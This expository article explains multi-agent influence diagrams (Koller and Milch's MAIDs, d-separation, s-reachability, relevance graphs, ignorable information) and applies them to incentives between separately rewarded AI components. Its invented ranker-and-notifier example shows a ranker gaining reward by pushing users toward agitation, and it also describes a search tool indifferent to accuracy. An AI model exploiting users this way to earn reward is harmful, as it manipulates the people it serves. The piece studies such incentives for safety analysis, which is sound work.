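# Multi-agent influence diagrams for detecting incentives between AI components

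## Separately rewarded components and how a diagram represents them

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of a situation in which several decision-makers, each with its own payoff, observe and act on shared variables. Its nodes are decisions, payoffs and uncertain quantities. Its arrows show what depends on what, and what each decision-maker knows when choosing. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced MAIDs as a compact way to write down games and solve them. AI safety researchers have since used them to work out, before a system runs, what its components would gain by influencing one another. A component here is a part of an AI system that chooses actions and learns from, or is scored by, a reward of its own.

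### Why one system contains several optimisers

Some reasons for splitting a system into separately rewarded parts are technical. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) studies compound AI systems, in which language models, search tools and conventional machine-learning models pass their outputs to one another. Such systems are hard to optimise end to end because many of their parts are not differentiable, which rules out gradient methods for those parts. The settings also vary in type (a prompt is text, a hyperparameter is a number), and every trial of the whole system costs money. *Optimas* gives each component a local reward function, a learned score for that component's output alone, and trains it so that outputs with higher scores also lead to better overall results. Across five systems, the method improved results by a relative average of 11.92%.

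However, Wu and colleagues had to keep refitting the scores during optimisation so that local rewards continued to agree with the overall reward. After an update to one component, the same upstream output could lead to a different final result, and downstream components received inputs unlike those on which their scores had been fitted. In a product where different teams own different models, nobody may be responsible for this refitting.

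Ownership is the other main reason that components are rewarded separately. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to catalogue ways that machine-learning systems become costly to maintain. One model often takes its inputs from another that a different team owns and may change at any time. Two systems can also influence each other "indirectly through the world", which the paper calls a hidden feedback loop. For example, one system might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews. Improving the first changes what users click, and the second changes its behaviour in response. Sculley and colleagues treated such loops mainly as a problem of maintenance and prediction, but one of the two systems could also earn more reward by exploiting the loop, which is the possibility that matters here.

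Mobile notifications are an ordinary example. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn system that repeatedly decides whether to send a user the top notification in a queue. It observes, among other things, when the user last visited and how often they visited in the past week, and its reward is a visit in the next time step. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later LinkedIn system that adds predicted clicks to the reward and subtracts a penalty for volume, since too many messages tire people. The click predictions come from models that LinkedIn already used to rank notifications, so one model's output is part of another's reward. Any other model in the product that changes how often people visit, such as one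 that orders the main feed, will also change what the notification system observes and therefore what it does, even if no engineer intended this.

Several trained modules can count as one agent. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's push notification system for its video app Douyin. A "planning agent" schedules the next time to consider a message, and an "execution agent" decides whether to send it. Both work towards the same target return, which counts user activity and subtracts a weighted penalty for users who switch notifications off. In a MAID they would most naturally be two decisions of one agent. If the app's feed ranker has a different target, it would be a second agent.

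Teams of language-model agents also vary in whether they share a reward. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works by type of reward. Ten used a shared reward, four individual rewards, three role-specific rewards, and fifteen a hybrid; most of the rest had no reward scheme to classify. The counts show that both shared and separate rewards occur, but because Zhang selected the works by hand, they don't estimate how common each is across the field. Agents with one shared reward can still fail to coordinate, but none can gain reward while another loses it.

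### A ranker and a notifier

Most of what follows uses a small example with invented numbers that are simple enough to check by hand.

A ranker chooses whether to show a user balanced or sensational content. The user becomes agitated with probability 0.2 after balanced content and 0.8 after sensational content, and otherwise stays calm. A notifier then observes whether the user is calm or agitated, but not which content the ranker chose, and either sends a notification or holds it.

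The ranker receives 3 for balanced content and nothing for sensational content, plus 10 if the notifier sends a notification. The notifier's reward depends on the user's state and on its own action:

| User's state | Notifier holds | Notifier sends |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | −1 |
| Agitated | −2 | −1 |

One can read the 10 as credit for the return visit that a notification tends to bring, and a ranker scored on engagement would share that credit. The notifier loses 1 for every message, which resembles LinkedIn's volume penalty. It loses 2 for leaving an agitated user alone, perhaps because such a user may not come back. Real notifiers observe things like visit times rather than moods, so "agitated" stands for any user feature that the ranker can change and the notifier can detect.

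Neither reward contains a term for making the user agitated.

### From influence diagrams to MAIDs

The diagram for this example descends from a tool for a single decision-maker. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s for use in decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. By their own later account, they replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees with one picture that shows both the order of decisions and the information behind them (Howard and Matheson, 2005). They also wanted people without mathematical training to be able to read the diagrams, and *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) begins by observing that formal descriptions communicate poorly with most people. That text had circulated as a technical report from 1981 and in a 1984 collection, but it reached a journal only in 2005, in a special issue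 that Horvitz (2005) introduced in *From the Guest Editor*. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2005) argued that the original diagrams had only a mild effect on research in automated reasoning because they lacked a formal account of features such as independence between variables. Bayesian networks, which are defined by those features, became the centre of attention instead. Koller and Milch's MAIDs combine the decisions and payoffs of an influence diagram with the independence rules of a Bayesian network, and allow more than one agent.

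The underlying object is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG: a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no route along the arrows ever returns to its starting point. The nodes with an arrow into a given node are its parents, and the nodes reachable from it along the arrows are its descendants. In a Bayesian network each node is a variable and carries a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. For the user's state in the example, the table has two rows:

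| Content | Probability of calm | Probability of agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sensational | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete outcome.

A MAID has three types of node. Chance nodes, usually drawn as circles or ovals, are variables that no agent chooses, and they have probability tables as in a Bayesian network. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, each belong to one agent and have no table until that agent adopts one. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, also belong to one agent each, and their parents' values determine their own. An agent's total utility is the sum of its utility nodes. In Koller and Milch's definition, no arrow may leave a utility node, so if another component observes a payoff, a separate chance node must represent that information.

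The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's probabilities or payoff depend on the variable at the tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the agent observes the variable at the tail before choosing. Some authors draw information edges as dotted lines.

The ranker and notifier need five nodes:

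- $R$, the ranker's decision: balanced or sensational content.
- $S$, a chance node for the user's state: calm or agitated.
- $N$, the notifier's decision: send or hold.
- $U_R$, the ranker's utility node.
- $U_N$, the notifier's utility node.

Six arrows join them:

- $R \to S$: the content changes the probability that the user becomes agitated.
- $S \to N$: the notifier observes the user's state before it acts. This is the only information edge.
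- $R \to U_R$: the ranker earns 3 for balanced content.
- $N \to U_R$: the ranker earns 10 when a notification goes out.
- $S \to U_N$ and $N \to U_N$: the notifier's reward depends on the user's state and on its own action.

The missing arrows are also modelling assumptions. Without an arrow $R \to N$, the notifier cannot treat agitated users differently depending on what agitated them. Without $S \to U_R$, the ranker's reward does not depend directly on the user's state. Omitting $N \to S$ assumes that the notification itself neither calms nor agitates anyone within the period modelled. A designer who doubts this last assumption has to add a second node for the user's state after the notification.

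What a decision-maker cannot observe is harder to see in a game tree, the older way of drawing games, than in a MAID. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares the two on a hiring problem. A worker, who is by nature either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. A game tree branches at every event, so it needs four nodes for the algorithm's one decision, with dotted lines joining the nodes that the algorithm cannot tell apart. The MAID has one node for that decision and no arrow into it from temperament.

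Hammond and colleagues also separate the graph from its payoffs and probabilities. The graph records what each agent observes and which variables each reward depends on. An engineer may well know the graph of a planned system long before anyone can estimate how often sensational content agitates people, and some conclusions follow from the graph alone.

The first MAID that Koller and Milch drew has the same basic structure as the ranker and notifier. Alice may build a patio and wants an ocean view from it, so she considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden that blocks the view. Bob cannot detect the poison, but he can see whether the tree looks sick and may pay for a tree doctor. When Alice later decides whether to build the patio, she knows whether the doctor came but not the tree's condition. Like the ranker's choice, Alice's first choice changes something that another agent observes, and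 that agent's response affects her payoff.

### Reading independence from the graph

Much of what an analyst can learn from a MAID without numbers depends on a test called d-separation. It determines whether learning one variable's value can change the analyst's beliefs about another, given a set of variables whose values are already known. To apply it, the analyst traces every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks how the arrows meet at each node in between.

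- A chain has the form $X \to W \to Z$. Information passes along it until the analyst knows $W$. The content affects the notification through the user's state, for instance, and an analyst who already knows that state gains nothing along this path from also learning the content.
- A fork has the form $X \leftarrow W \to Z$, with $W$ as a common source. It too is open until the analyst knows $W$. The sight of an agitated user is evidence of sensational content, and therefore of a lower content payment to the ranker. Anyone who knows the content can ignore the user's mood when working out that payment.
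- A collider has the form $X \to W \leftarrow Z$ and behaves the other way round. The path is closed to begin with, and opens when the analyst learns $W$ or one of its descendants. Suppose that a phone stays silent if its battery is flat or if the notifier held the message, and that the two causes are unrelated. Once someone knows that the phone stayed silent, finding the battery full shows that the notifier must have held the message.

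A single closed node blocks a path. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

Suppose that the analyst knows $S$. Three paths connect the decisions $R$ and $N$. The path $R \to S \to N$ is blocked because it is a chain through a known node. The path $R \to U_R \leftarrow N$ is blocked because the ranker's reward is a collider that the analyst has not seen. The path $R \to S \to U_N \leftarrow N$ is blocked both at $S$ and at the notifier's reward. Given the user's state, the content therefore carries no information about the notification. If the analyst does not know $S$, the first path is open and the content may be informative.

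The word "may" is needed because an open path shows only that a dependence is possible. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) states the standard result that d-separated variables are independent under every set of probabilities that fits the graph, whereas d-connected variables are dependent under at least one such set. If the graph is right, d-separation therefore guarantees independence, but d-connected variables can also be independent if the actual probabilities cancel the dependence. The same limit applies to the graphical tests for incentives that researchers later built on d-separation, including those for what a single optimiser would want to observe or control.

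The arrows between chance nodes in a MAID also only have to fit the probabilities; they need not run from cause to effect. They are causal in the ranker and notifier example, but an analyst who wants to predict the effect of changing a system has to assume explicitly that the arrows are causal.

### Decision rules, expected reward and equilibrium

A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision, for each observation the agent might make. The ranker observes nothing, so its rule is a single probability of choosing balanced content. The notifier's rule has two probabilities, one for sending to a calm user and one for sending to an agitated user. An agent's policy is the full set of its decision rules, and here each agent has only one rule. If neither agent randomises, the ranker has two possible policies and the notifier has four: always send, always hold, send only to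 calm users, or send only to agitated users.

A decision rule has exactly the form of a probability table. Once every decision has a rule, the whole MAID therefore becomes a Bayesian network, and the probability of any outcome is a product. With $\pi_R$ and $\pi_N$ for the two rules,

$$\Pr(r, s, n) = \pi_R(r) \cdot \Pr(s \mid r) \cdot \pi_N(n \mid s).$$

An agent's expected utility, or expected reward, is the sum over all outcomes of the outcome's probability times the agent's payoff in it. Suppose that the ranker always picks balanced content, and that the notifier ignores the user and tosses a fair coin. The user is calm and receives a message with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and is calm without a message equally often. The two outcomes with an agitated user have probability 0.1 each. The ranker expects 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8. The notifier expects

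$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.7.$$

To predict what optimising agents will do, game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Writing $EU_i$ for agent $i$'s expected utility, $\pi_i$ for its policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

$$EU_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \geq EU_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})$$

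for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$ open to that agent. The pair of policies just described fails the condition. With balanced content, a notifier that always held its messages would expect 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, which is better than −0.7, so an optimiser would not go on tossing the coin.

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates this with a threat of retaliation. A deterrer either means its threat or is bluffing, and an adversary either attacks or does not. If the threat is real and the adversary attacks, both lose 1,000. If the threat is real and the adversary holds back, the deterrer gains 1 and the adversary loses 1. If the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary attacks, the adversary gains 1 and the deterrer loses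 1. If the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary holds back, both get 0. There are two equilibria without randomisation. In one, the threat is real and the adversary holds back. In the other, the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. The definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to choose one over the other, and it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach either. Any prediction drawn from an equilibrium therefore also assumes that training makes each component good at optimising its own reward.

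In the ranker's diagram, the path $R \to S \to N \to U_R$ runs from the ranker's decision, through the user's state and the notifier's decision, to the ranker's reward. If the notifier decides by coin toss, the path has no effect, because notifications go out equally often whatever the ranker shows. If the notifier treats calm and agitated users differently, the ranker's choice of content changes how often it receives its reward of 10. This gives the ranker an incentive to influence the user's mood, even though neither team put that incentive into a reward. The size of the incentive, and whether it favours calm or agitation, depend on the notifier's decision rule, which the ranker's designers may never have seen.

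## 2001 to 2008: which decisions depend on which

An analyst cannot work out the ranker's best content without knowing how the notifier treats calm and agitated users. If the notifier's best rule also depended on the ranker's, it would not be obvious which to work out first. Koller and Milch showed how to tell from the graph alone whether one decision depends on another, and how to use these dependencies to split a large game into smaller ones.

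### The size of a game tree

In 2001, most algorithms for finding an equilibrium worked on the strategic form, a table with one entry for every combination of the players' complete plans. The table's size is typically exponential in the size of the game tree, which can itself be exponential in the number of decisions. A few algorithms worked directly on the tree, but even the tree is too large for games with many decisions.

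Koller and Milch illustrate the growth with a road that builders are extending from north to south through empty land. The plots along its two sides belong to $n$ owners. When the road reaches a plot, its owner chooses what to build there. The owner's payoff depends on the building, the owner's private information about what the land suits, and what stands to the north, to the south and across the road. Each owner can see only the two plots immediately to the north, one on each side of the road, and so chooses without knowing what the owners across the road or to the south will build.

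The MAID for this game has $n$ chance nodes for the private information and $n$ decision nodes, each with at most three information edges, so its size grows in proportion to $n$. A game tree has to split on all $2n$ variables. If each variable has three possible values, the tree has $3^{2n}$ leaves, which is 6,561 for four owners.

The strategic form is far larger. An owner who observes three variables with three values each needs a choice of building for each of 27 possible observations, which makes $3^{27}$ complete plans. The two northernmost owners observe only their own land and have $3^3 = 27$ plans each. For four owners the table has

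$$(3^{27})^2 \times (3^3)^2 = 3^{60} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{28}$$

entries. Koller and Milch print about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$, which equals $3^{58}$ and does not follow from their own formula, so it is probably a slip. No computer could store a table of either size.

A MAID drawn in the obvious way can be exponentially larger than the game tree when early moves determine which later decisions arise. The tree leaves out branches that never occur, but the MAID includes every decision and every combination of its parents' values.

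### Strategic relevance

A decision $D$ strategically relies on another decision $D'$ if the best rule at $D$ can change when the rule at $D'$ changes. Koller and Milch define this precisely by comparing two full sets of decision rules, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that differ only at $D'$. If some rule at $D$ is optimal when the other decisions follow $\pi$ but not when they follow $\pi'$, then $D$ relies on $D'$, and $D'$ is strategically relevant to $D$.

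The ranker relies on the notifier in this sense. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the notifier sends a message to a calm user, and $p_a$ the probability that it sends one to an agitated user. The ranker expects

$$3 + 10\,(0.8\,p_c + 0.2\,p_a)$$

from balanced content and

$$10\,(0.2\,p_c + 0.8\,p_a)$$

from sensational content. The second amount minus the first is $6(p_a - p_c) - 3$. Sensational content is therefore better for the ranker whenever the notifier is more likely to message agitated users than calm ones by a margin of over 0.5, and balanced content is better when the margin is smaller. A notifier that messages everyone gives the ranker 13 for balanced content and 10 for sensational content.

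The definition needs care when some observations never occur. Hammond and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis from different companies that park in turn outside one of two neighbouring hotels. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for its guests. The second taxi sees where the first has parked, so it can choose its best reply without knowing the first taxi's rule.

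Suppose, however, that the first taxi always parks at the expensive hotel. The second taxi's rule can then include a foolish reply to a taxi at the cheap hotel and still count as optimal, because that reply is never used. If the first taxi switches to the cheap hotel, the same rule is no longer optimal, so under the 2001 definition, read literally, the second taxi would rely on the first. Hammond and colleagues use the version from the 2003 journal article, which adds a condition so that poor choices at observations of zero probability do not count as reliance.

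### The s-reachability test

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing every possible pair of policies. The graphical test avoids this by asking what an agent needs to know in order to choose well. A rule at $D$ is optimal if, for every observation $o$ that occurs with positive probability, it picks an action $d$ that maximises

$$\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}_D} \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid D = d,\ \mathbf{Pa}(D) = o\,\right].$$

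Here $\mathbf{Pa}(D)$ is the set of variables the agent observes at $D$, and $\mathbf{U}_D$ is the set of the agent's rewards that are descendants of $D$. The agent's other rewards don't matter at this point because the decision cannot affect them. If the rule at $D'$ cannot change this expected value, $D$ does not rely on $D'$.

Koller and Milch turn this into a test on the graph, called s-reachability:

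1. Add a new node to the diagram with a single arrow, into $D'$. It represents the choice of decision rule at $D'$.
2. Treat $D$ and everything the agent observes at $D$ as known.
3. Look for an open path, by the rules of d-separation, from the new node to any reward in $\mathbf{U}_D$.

If there is such a path, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$. The definition needs the new node because an agent can know what another agent did without knowing the rule the other agent used to choose it.

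For the notifier, the relevant reward is $U_N$, and the known variables are $N$ and the user's state $S$. The new node points into $R$, and two paths lead on from there. The path through $S$ to $U_N$ is blocked because the notifier observes $S$. The other path is blocked at the ranker's reward, which is an unobserved collider. $R$ is therefore not s-reachable from $N$.

For the ranker, the relevant reward is $U_R$ and the only known variable is $R$. If we add a node pointing into $N$, it has an open path through $N$ to $U_R$, so $N$ is s-reachable from $R$. Unlike d-separation, s-reachability can hold in one direction but not the other.

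Koller and Milch prove two theorems about the test. The soundness theorem states that if $D'$ is not s-reachable from $D$, then $D$ does not rely on $D'$, for any payoffs and probabilities on the graph. An analyst who trusts the graph of the running example therefore does not need to measure how often sensational content agitates people to conclude that the notifier does not rely on the ranker.

The completeness theorem is weaker. If $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$, it guarantees that $D$ relies on $D'$ for at least one set of payoffs and probabilities on that graph, but the actual system may have different ones. Suppose that the ranker receives 4 for each notification instead of 10. The advantage of sensational content becomes $2.4(p_a - p_c) - 3$, which is negative for every rule the notifier could adopt. The ranker then always does best with balanced content and does not rely on the notifier.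 The graph is the same in both cases, so no test based only on the graph could distinguish them.

The relevance graph combines the results for all pairs of decisions and contains only the decision nodes. An arrow runs from each decision to every decision it relies on, or strictly, to every decision that is s-reachable from it. In the running example, the graph is a single arrow from $R$ to $N$. An existing algorithm for tracing open paths finds every decision s-reachable from a given one in time proportional to the number of nodes, so computing the whole graph takes time quadratic in the size of the MAID. The open-source Python code that Hammond and colleagues published in 2021 computes the graph automatically. The direction of the arrows varies between papers, because Koller and Milch reversed it in their 2003 journal article and later authors follow either convention.

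### Who needs to know whose rule

Koller and Milch draw five small diagrams to show how relevance depends on what agents observe and what determines their rewards. Each diagram has two agents, here called A and B, who make one decision each.

| Situation | Does A rely on B? | Does B rely on A? |
|---|---|---|
| B sees A's move, and both rewards depend on both moves | Yes | No |
| B sees a chance outcome that A influences, and A's move affects B's reward only through that outcome | Yes | No |
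| A and B move simultaneously, and both rewards depend on both moves | Yes | Yes |
| A and B move simultaneously, and only B's reward depends on the other's move | No | Yes |
| A sees a card and bets, B sees only A's bet, and both rewards depend on the card and on both bets | Yes | Yes |

When B sees everything about A's move that matters to B's reward, B can respond to what has happened without knowing A's rule. The second taxi and the notifier are both in this position, though in the notifier's case the user's mood is a chance outcome in between. Koller and Milch call such information "perfect enough".

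Two simultaneous decisions rely on each other only if each agent's reward depends on the other's move. If A's reward does not depend on B's move, A can choose without considering B, and B can then choose a reply to A's decision rule.

In the card game, B sees A's move but still needs to know A's rule to choose the best reply, because the rule determines what the move reveals about the card. Suppose the card is equally likely to be high or low. After A bets, B can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 2 if the card is high and wins 2 if it is low. If A bets only with a high card, a bet means the card is high, and B should fold. If A bets with every card, a bet reveals nothing about the card. Calling then has an expected value of 0, which is better than losing 1, so B should call.

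A's bet is a collider between the card and the new node for A's rule, so once B has seen the bet, the path from A's rule through the bet and the card to B's reward is open. The hiring algorithm is in B's position because it observes a worker's degree but not their temperament. The value of a degree as evidence depends on which workers choose to get one, and that choice depends on how the algorithm treats degrees. Hammond and colleagues therefore find that each decision relies on the other.

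The notifier would be in the same position with more realistic inputs. Suppose that it cannot observe moods and sees only whether the user opened the app late at night, which agitated users do with probability 0.6 and calm users with probability 0.3. By its reward table, sending is better than holding when the probability of agitation is above one half. If the ranker shows balanced content, a user who opened the app late is agitated with probability

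$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and the notifier should hold. If the ranker shows sensational content, the same calculation gives 8/9, and the notifier should send. The notifier now relies on the ranker, and the relevance graph has arrows in both directions. The original example is simple to solve only because the notifier observes exactly the variable that its reward depends on. When a component sees a proxy for that variable, its best rule may depend on how other components have shaped the population behind the proxy.

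### Solving a game in pieces

The relevance graph gives an order for solving the decisions. In the example of Alice and Bob's tree, Koller and Milch find that Bob's decision to call the tree doctor relies on neither of Alice's decisions. He sees whether the tree is sick, so it makes no difference to him whether poison caused the sickness, and his payoff does not depend on her patio.

Alice's decision about the patio relies on Bob's rule. She wants to know whether the tree will die, but she sees only whether a doctor came. How much she can infer about the tree's health from a visit, or from the lack of one, depends on when Bob calls doctors. Her decision to poison the tree relies on Bob's rule and also on her own later rule for the patio, since a clear view is worth more to her if she builds the patio. The relevance graph therefore has no cycles, even though neither player has full information,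 and the analyst can solve Bob's decision first, then the patio, then the poisoning.

Many games do have cycles, and the algorithm that Koller and Milch propose handles these by solving some decisions together. It depends on the strongly connected components of the relevance graph. A strongly connected component is a group of decisions in which one can get from each decision to every other along the arrows. (The word has nothing to do with AI components here, so "group" will stand for it below.) A decision that lies on no cycle is a group by itself. The algorithm runs as follows:

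1. Compute the relevance graph and divide it into the largest possible groups.
2. Treat each group as a single node. The graph of groups cannot contain a cycle, since any cycle would have merged its members into one group.
3. Give every decision a provisional rule that assigns some probability to every action.
4. Choose a group that relies on no unsolved group. Keep the rules at all other decisions fixed, which turns those decisions into chance nodes.
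5. Convert the remaining small game into a tree, find an equilibrium with a standard solver, and replace the group's provisional rules with the result.
6. Repeat from step 4 until every group has its rules.

The provisional rules at unsolved decisions do not affect whether the rules found for the current group are optimal, because that group does not rely on those decisions. Koller and Milch prove that if $D$ relies on none of the decisions in a set individually, an optimal rule at $D$ stays optimal even when the rules at all of them change at once.

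Because the relation has a direction, a game can be divided finely. A year earlier, La Mura's game networks had also used a form of strategic independence to break games into parts, but Koller and Milch point out that this relation was symmetric. A symmetric relation would mark Alice's and Bob's decisions as dependent without giving an order in which to solve them.

In the road game, each owner's decision relies on the decision across the road and the one directly to the south. It does not rely on decisions to the north, because the owner can see those buildings and the northern owners' private information does not affect this owner's payoff. The groups are therefore pairs of plots that face each other, and the algorithm solves them from south to north. Koller and Milch solved a road with 34 owners, as 17 small games, in about 1 hour and 21 minutes. The corresponding game tree has $3^{68}$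 leaves, or about $2.8 \times 10^{32}$. The running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

Roads suit the method unusually well because each group has only two decisions, however long the road is. If every decision relied on every other, there would be only one group, and the algorithm would pass the entire game to the standard solver. Koller and Milch said the most pressing open question about their algorithm was how to use the structure inside a group.

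The correctness proof also assumes perfect recall, meaning that at each decision an agent knows all of its own earlier actions and observations. If an agent with perfect recall cannot gain by changing any single decision rule, it cannot gain by changing several at once. An agent without perfect recall can sometimes gain only by changing several together. For example, an agent might have to press a left or right button in each of two rooms, and forget the first press before making the second. It receives 1 for pressing left both times, 2 for pressing right both times, and 0 otherwise. If its rule in each room is to press left, changing one rule would reduce its reward to 0, but changing both would double it. A model also lacks perfect recall if a system calls it twice without including the first call's input and output in the second.

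*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same decomposition to teams of agents that learn by trial and error. It uses relevance graphs to predict which training methods will work. If the graph has a cycle, agents that optimise their policies separately are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even if the diagram is fully known. Training the agents jointly corresponds to solving the whole group at once. The paper also proposes giving extra guidance to one chosen agent, which removes the cycle in the paper's diagrams.

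Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation task and in the cooperative card game Hanabi. With the guidance, separately trained agents did about as well as jointly trained ones in the navigation task, and as well or better in Hanabi. These results agree with the prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the cycle, because the guided agent also received an extra reward and neural network module. An ablation that kept the reward but left out the module did notably worse on the main task. They acknowledge that their method requires a complete diagram, which may be hard to specify in advance for a realistic system.

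Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, apply decomposition to models with one decision-maker. They cite the decomposition of MAIDs as a motivation for their models of computing systems made up of subsystems. In one example, a consumer lives for two periods, and savings are the only link between them. An analyst can therefore solve the second period for every level of savings, then use the answer to solve the first. They leave the extension to several agents for future work.

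### The ranker and notifier solved

In the original example, the single arrow from $R$ to $N$ means that the analyst should solve the notifier first. Whatever the ranker chooses, the notifier's reward is higher for holding when the user is calm (0 against −1) and for sending when the user is agitated (−1 against −2).

With the notifier's rule fixed, a notification goes out exactly when the user is agitated:

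| Content | Payment for content | Probability of a notification | Ranker's expected reward | Notifier's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 0.2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | −0.2 |
| Sensational | 0 | 0.8 | 0 + 8 = 8 | −0.8 |

The ranker chooses sensational content. It loses the 3 points that its designers assigned to balanced content but gains 6 points in additional credit for notifications. The share of agitated users rises from 20% to 80%.

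This is the only Nash equilibrium. Both moods occur with positive probability whatever the ranker does, and the notifier has a strictly better action in each, so no other notifier rule can be part of an equilibrium. Given that rule, the ranker strictly prefers sensational content. The prediction therefore does not depend on choosing among several equilibria, unlike in the game of deterrence.

The notifier is also worse off than it would be with balanced content, although its own rule is the best available. If it could commit to never sending anything, the ranker would choose balanced content, and the notifier's expected reward would be −0.4 instead of −0.8. But a notifier that optimises its own reward would break that commitment, because leaving an agitated user alone reduces its reward by 2, while sending a message reduces it by only 1.

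The graph alone does not determine the ranker's choice. If each notification earned the ranker 4, as in the earlier variation, the ranker would get 3.8 from balanced content and 3.2 from sensational content.

### Information that an agent can ignore

Observations also make games harder to solve, because the number of possible rules at a decision grows exponentially with the number of variables the agent sees. In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, a 2002 manuscript released as a technical report in 2008, Milch and Koller worked out when an analyst can delete information edges from a MAID. They call a deletion safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original, whatever the payoffs and probabilities.

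They start with a test for whether an agent can ignore an observation. A variable is ignorable at a decision if, for any probabilities and rewards and any rules the other decisions follow, the agent has an optimal rule that doesn't use it. This holds exactly when the variable is d-separated from the agent's relevant rewards, given the decision and everything else the agent observes there. Suppose an engineer lets the notifier see the ranker's choice of content as well as the user's mood. The content can affect the notifier's reward only through the mood, which the notifier already sees. The notifier can therefore ignore the content, and an analyst can leave out the edge from the content to the notifier's decision. The edge from the mood has to stay, because the mood directly affects the notifier's reward.

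The simplest procedure, standard for diagrams with one agent, is to remove ignorable edges one decision at a time until none are left. Milch and Koller prove that this is also safe with several agents if they have adequate memory. However, it can miss edges that are removable only together. In one of their examples, a film star and a robot fan each choose between two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about this. Neither can ignore the sign while the other might be using it to choose, so the procedure keeps both edges from the sign. But if both edges are removed, neither agent can gain by looking at the sign again, and in the game's only equilibrium each picks a restaurant at random.

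Milch and Koller's alternative works in the opposite direction, starting by deleting all information edges. At each decision, it then considers restoring all the missing observations together, but restores only those that the agent could not ignore in the current diagram. It repeats this until nothing changes. For the film star and the robot, it restores no edges.

In an extended version of the road game, every owner can see all the buildings to the north. An owner in the $k$th row then sees $2(k-1)$ buildings and the suitability of the plot, which makes $3^{2k-1}$ possible observations, or more than a billion by the tenth row. Removing edges one decision at a time doesn't reduce this number, because each owner wants to predict the neighbour across the road, who sees the same buildings and might react to any of them. The method that adds edges back keeps only the two plots immediately to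 the north and the owner's private information. This leaves at most 27 possible observations, few enough for the divide-and-conquer algorithm to solve the game. When the relevance graph has no cycles, both methods produce the same diagram, so adding edges back helps only where decisions rely on one another.

The method can fail when an agent forgets an earlier decision. Suppose that the star has to choose a restaurant again a week later, would like to pick the same one both times, and has forgotten the first choice. The star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot does not. Using this fact for only one choice gains nothing, but using it for both lets the star choose consistently while remaining unpredictable to the robot. Since the method examines one decision at a time, it leaves out the edges from this fact to both decisions. In the smaller diagram's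 equilibrium, the star chooses at random each night, which is not an equilibrium of the original diagram. Perfect recall excludes such cases, as does a weaker condition that Milch and Koller call sufficient recall.

A safe deletion can still lose some of the original equilibria, because safety guarantees only that every equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original. In another version of the example, the star no longer minds the robot and only wants the better meal. The robot knows which restaurant has better food but cares only about eating where the star eats. The robot chooses first, and the star sees its choice. In the equilibrium that suits both, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows.

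The usual procedure can delete this equilibrium in two steps. If the star follows the robot, the robot has company wherever it goes and loses nothing by ignoring the quality of the food, so the procedure removes the edge from food quality to the robot's decision. The robot's choice then carries no information about the food, so the star can ignore it, and the procedure removes the edge from the robot's decision to the star's. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one, the star now gets the better meal only half the time.

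The test is flawed because it measures only whether the robot would lose anything by ignoring the food, and leaves out the star's loss. Milch and Koller suggested that a better criterion would be whether any agent would care, but they left its definition to future work.

A search tool in a compound AI system could be in the robot's position. Suppose its reward depends only on whether a downstream model uses the document it returns, and the downstream model's reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer. If the downstream model uses whatever it receives, the search tool gets the same reward whether or not the document is accurate. If an analyst deleted the tool's access to evidence of accuracy from the diagram because the tool's own reward gives it no use for that evidence, the deletion would also remove the equilibrium in which the system gives accurate answers.

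## 2007 to 2011: the reasons an agent has to care about its choice

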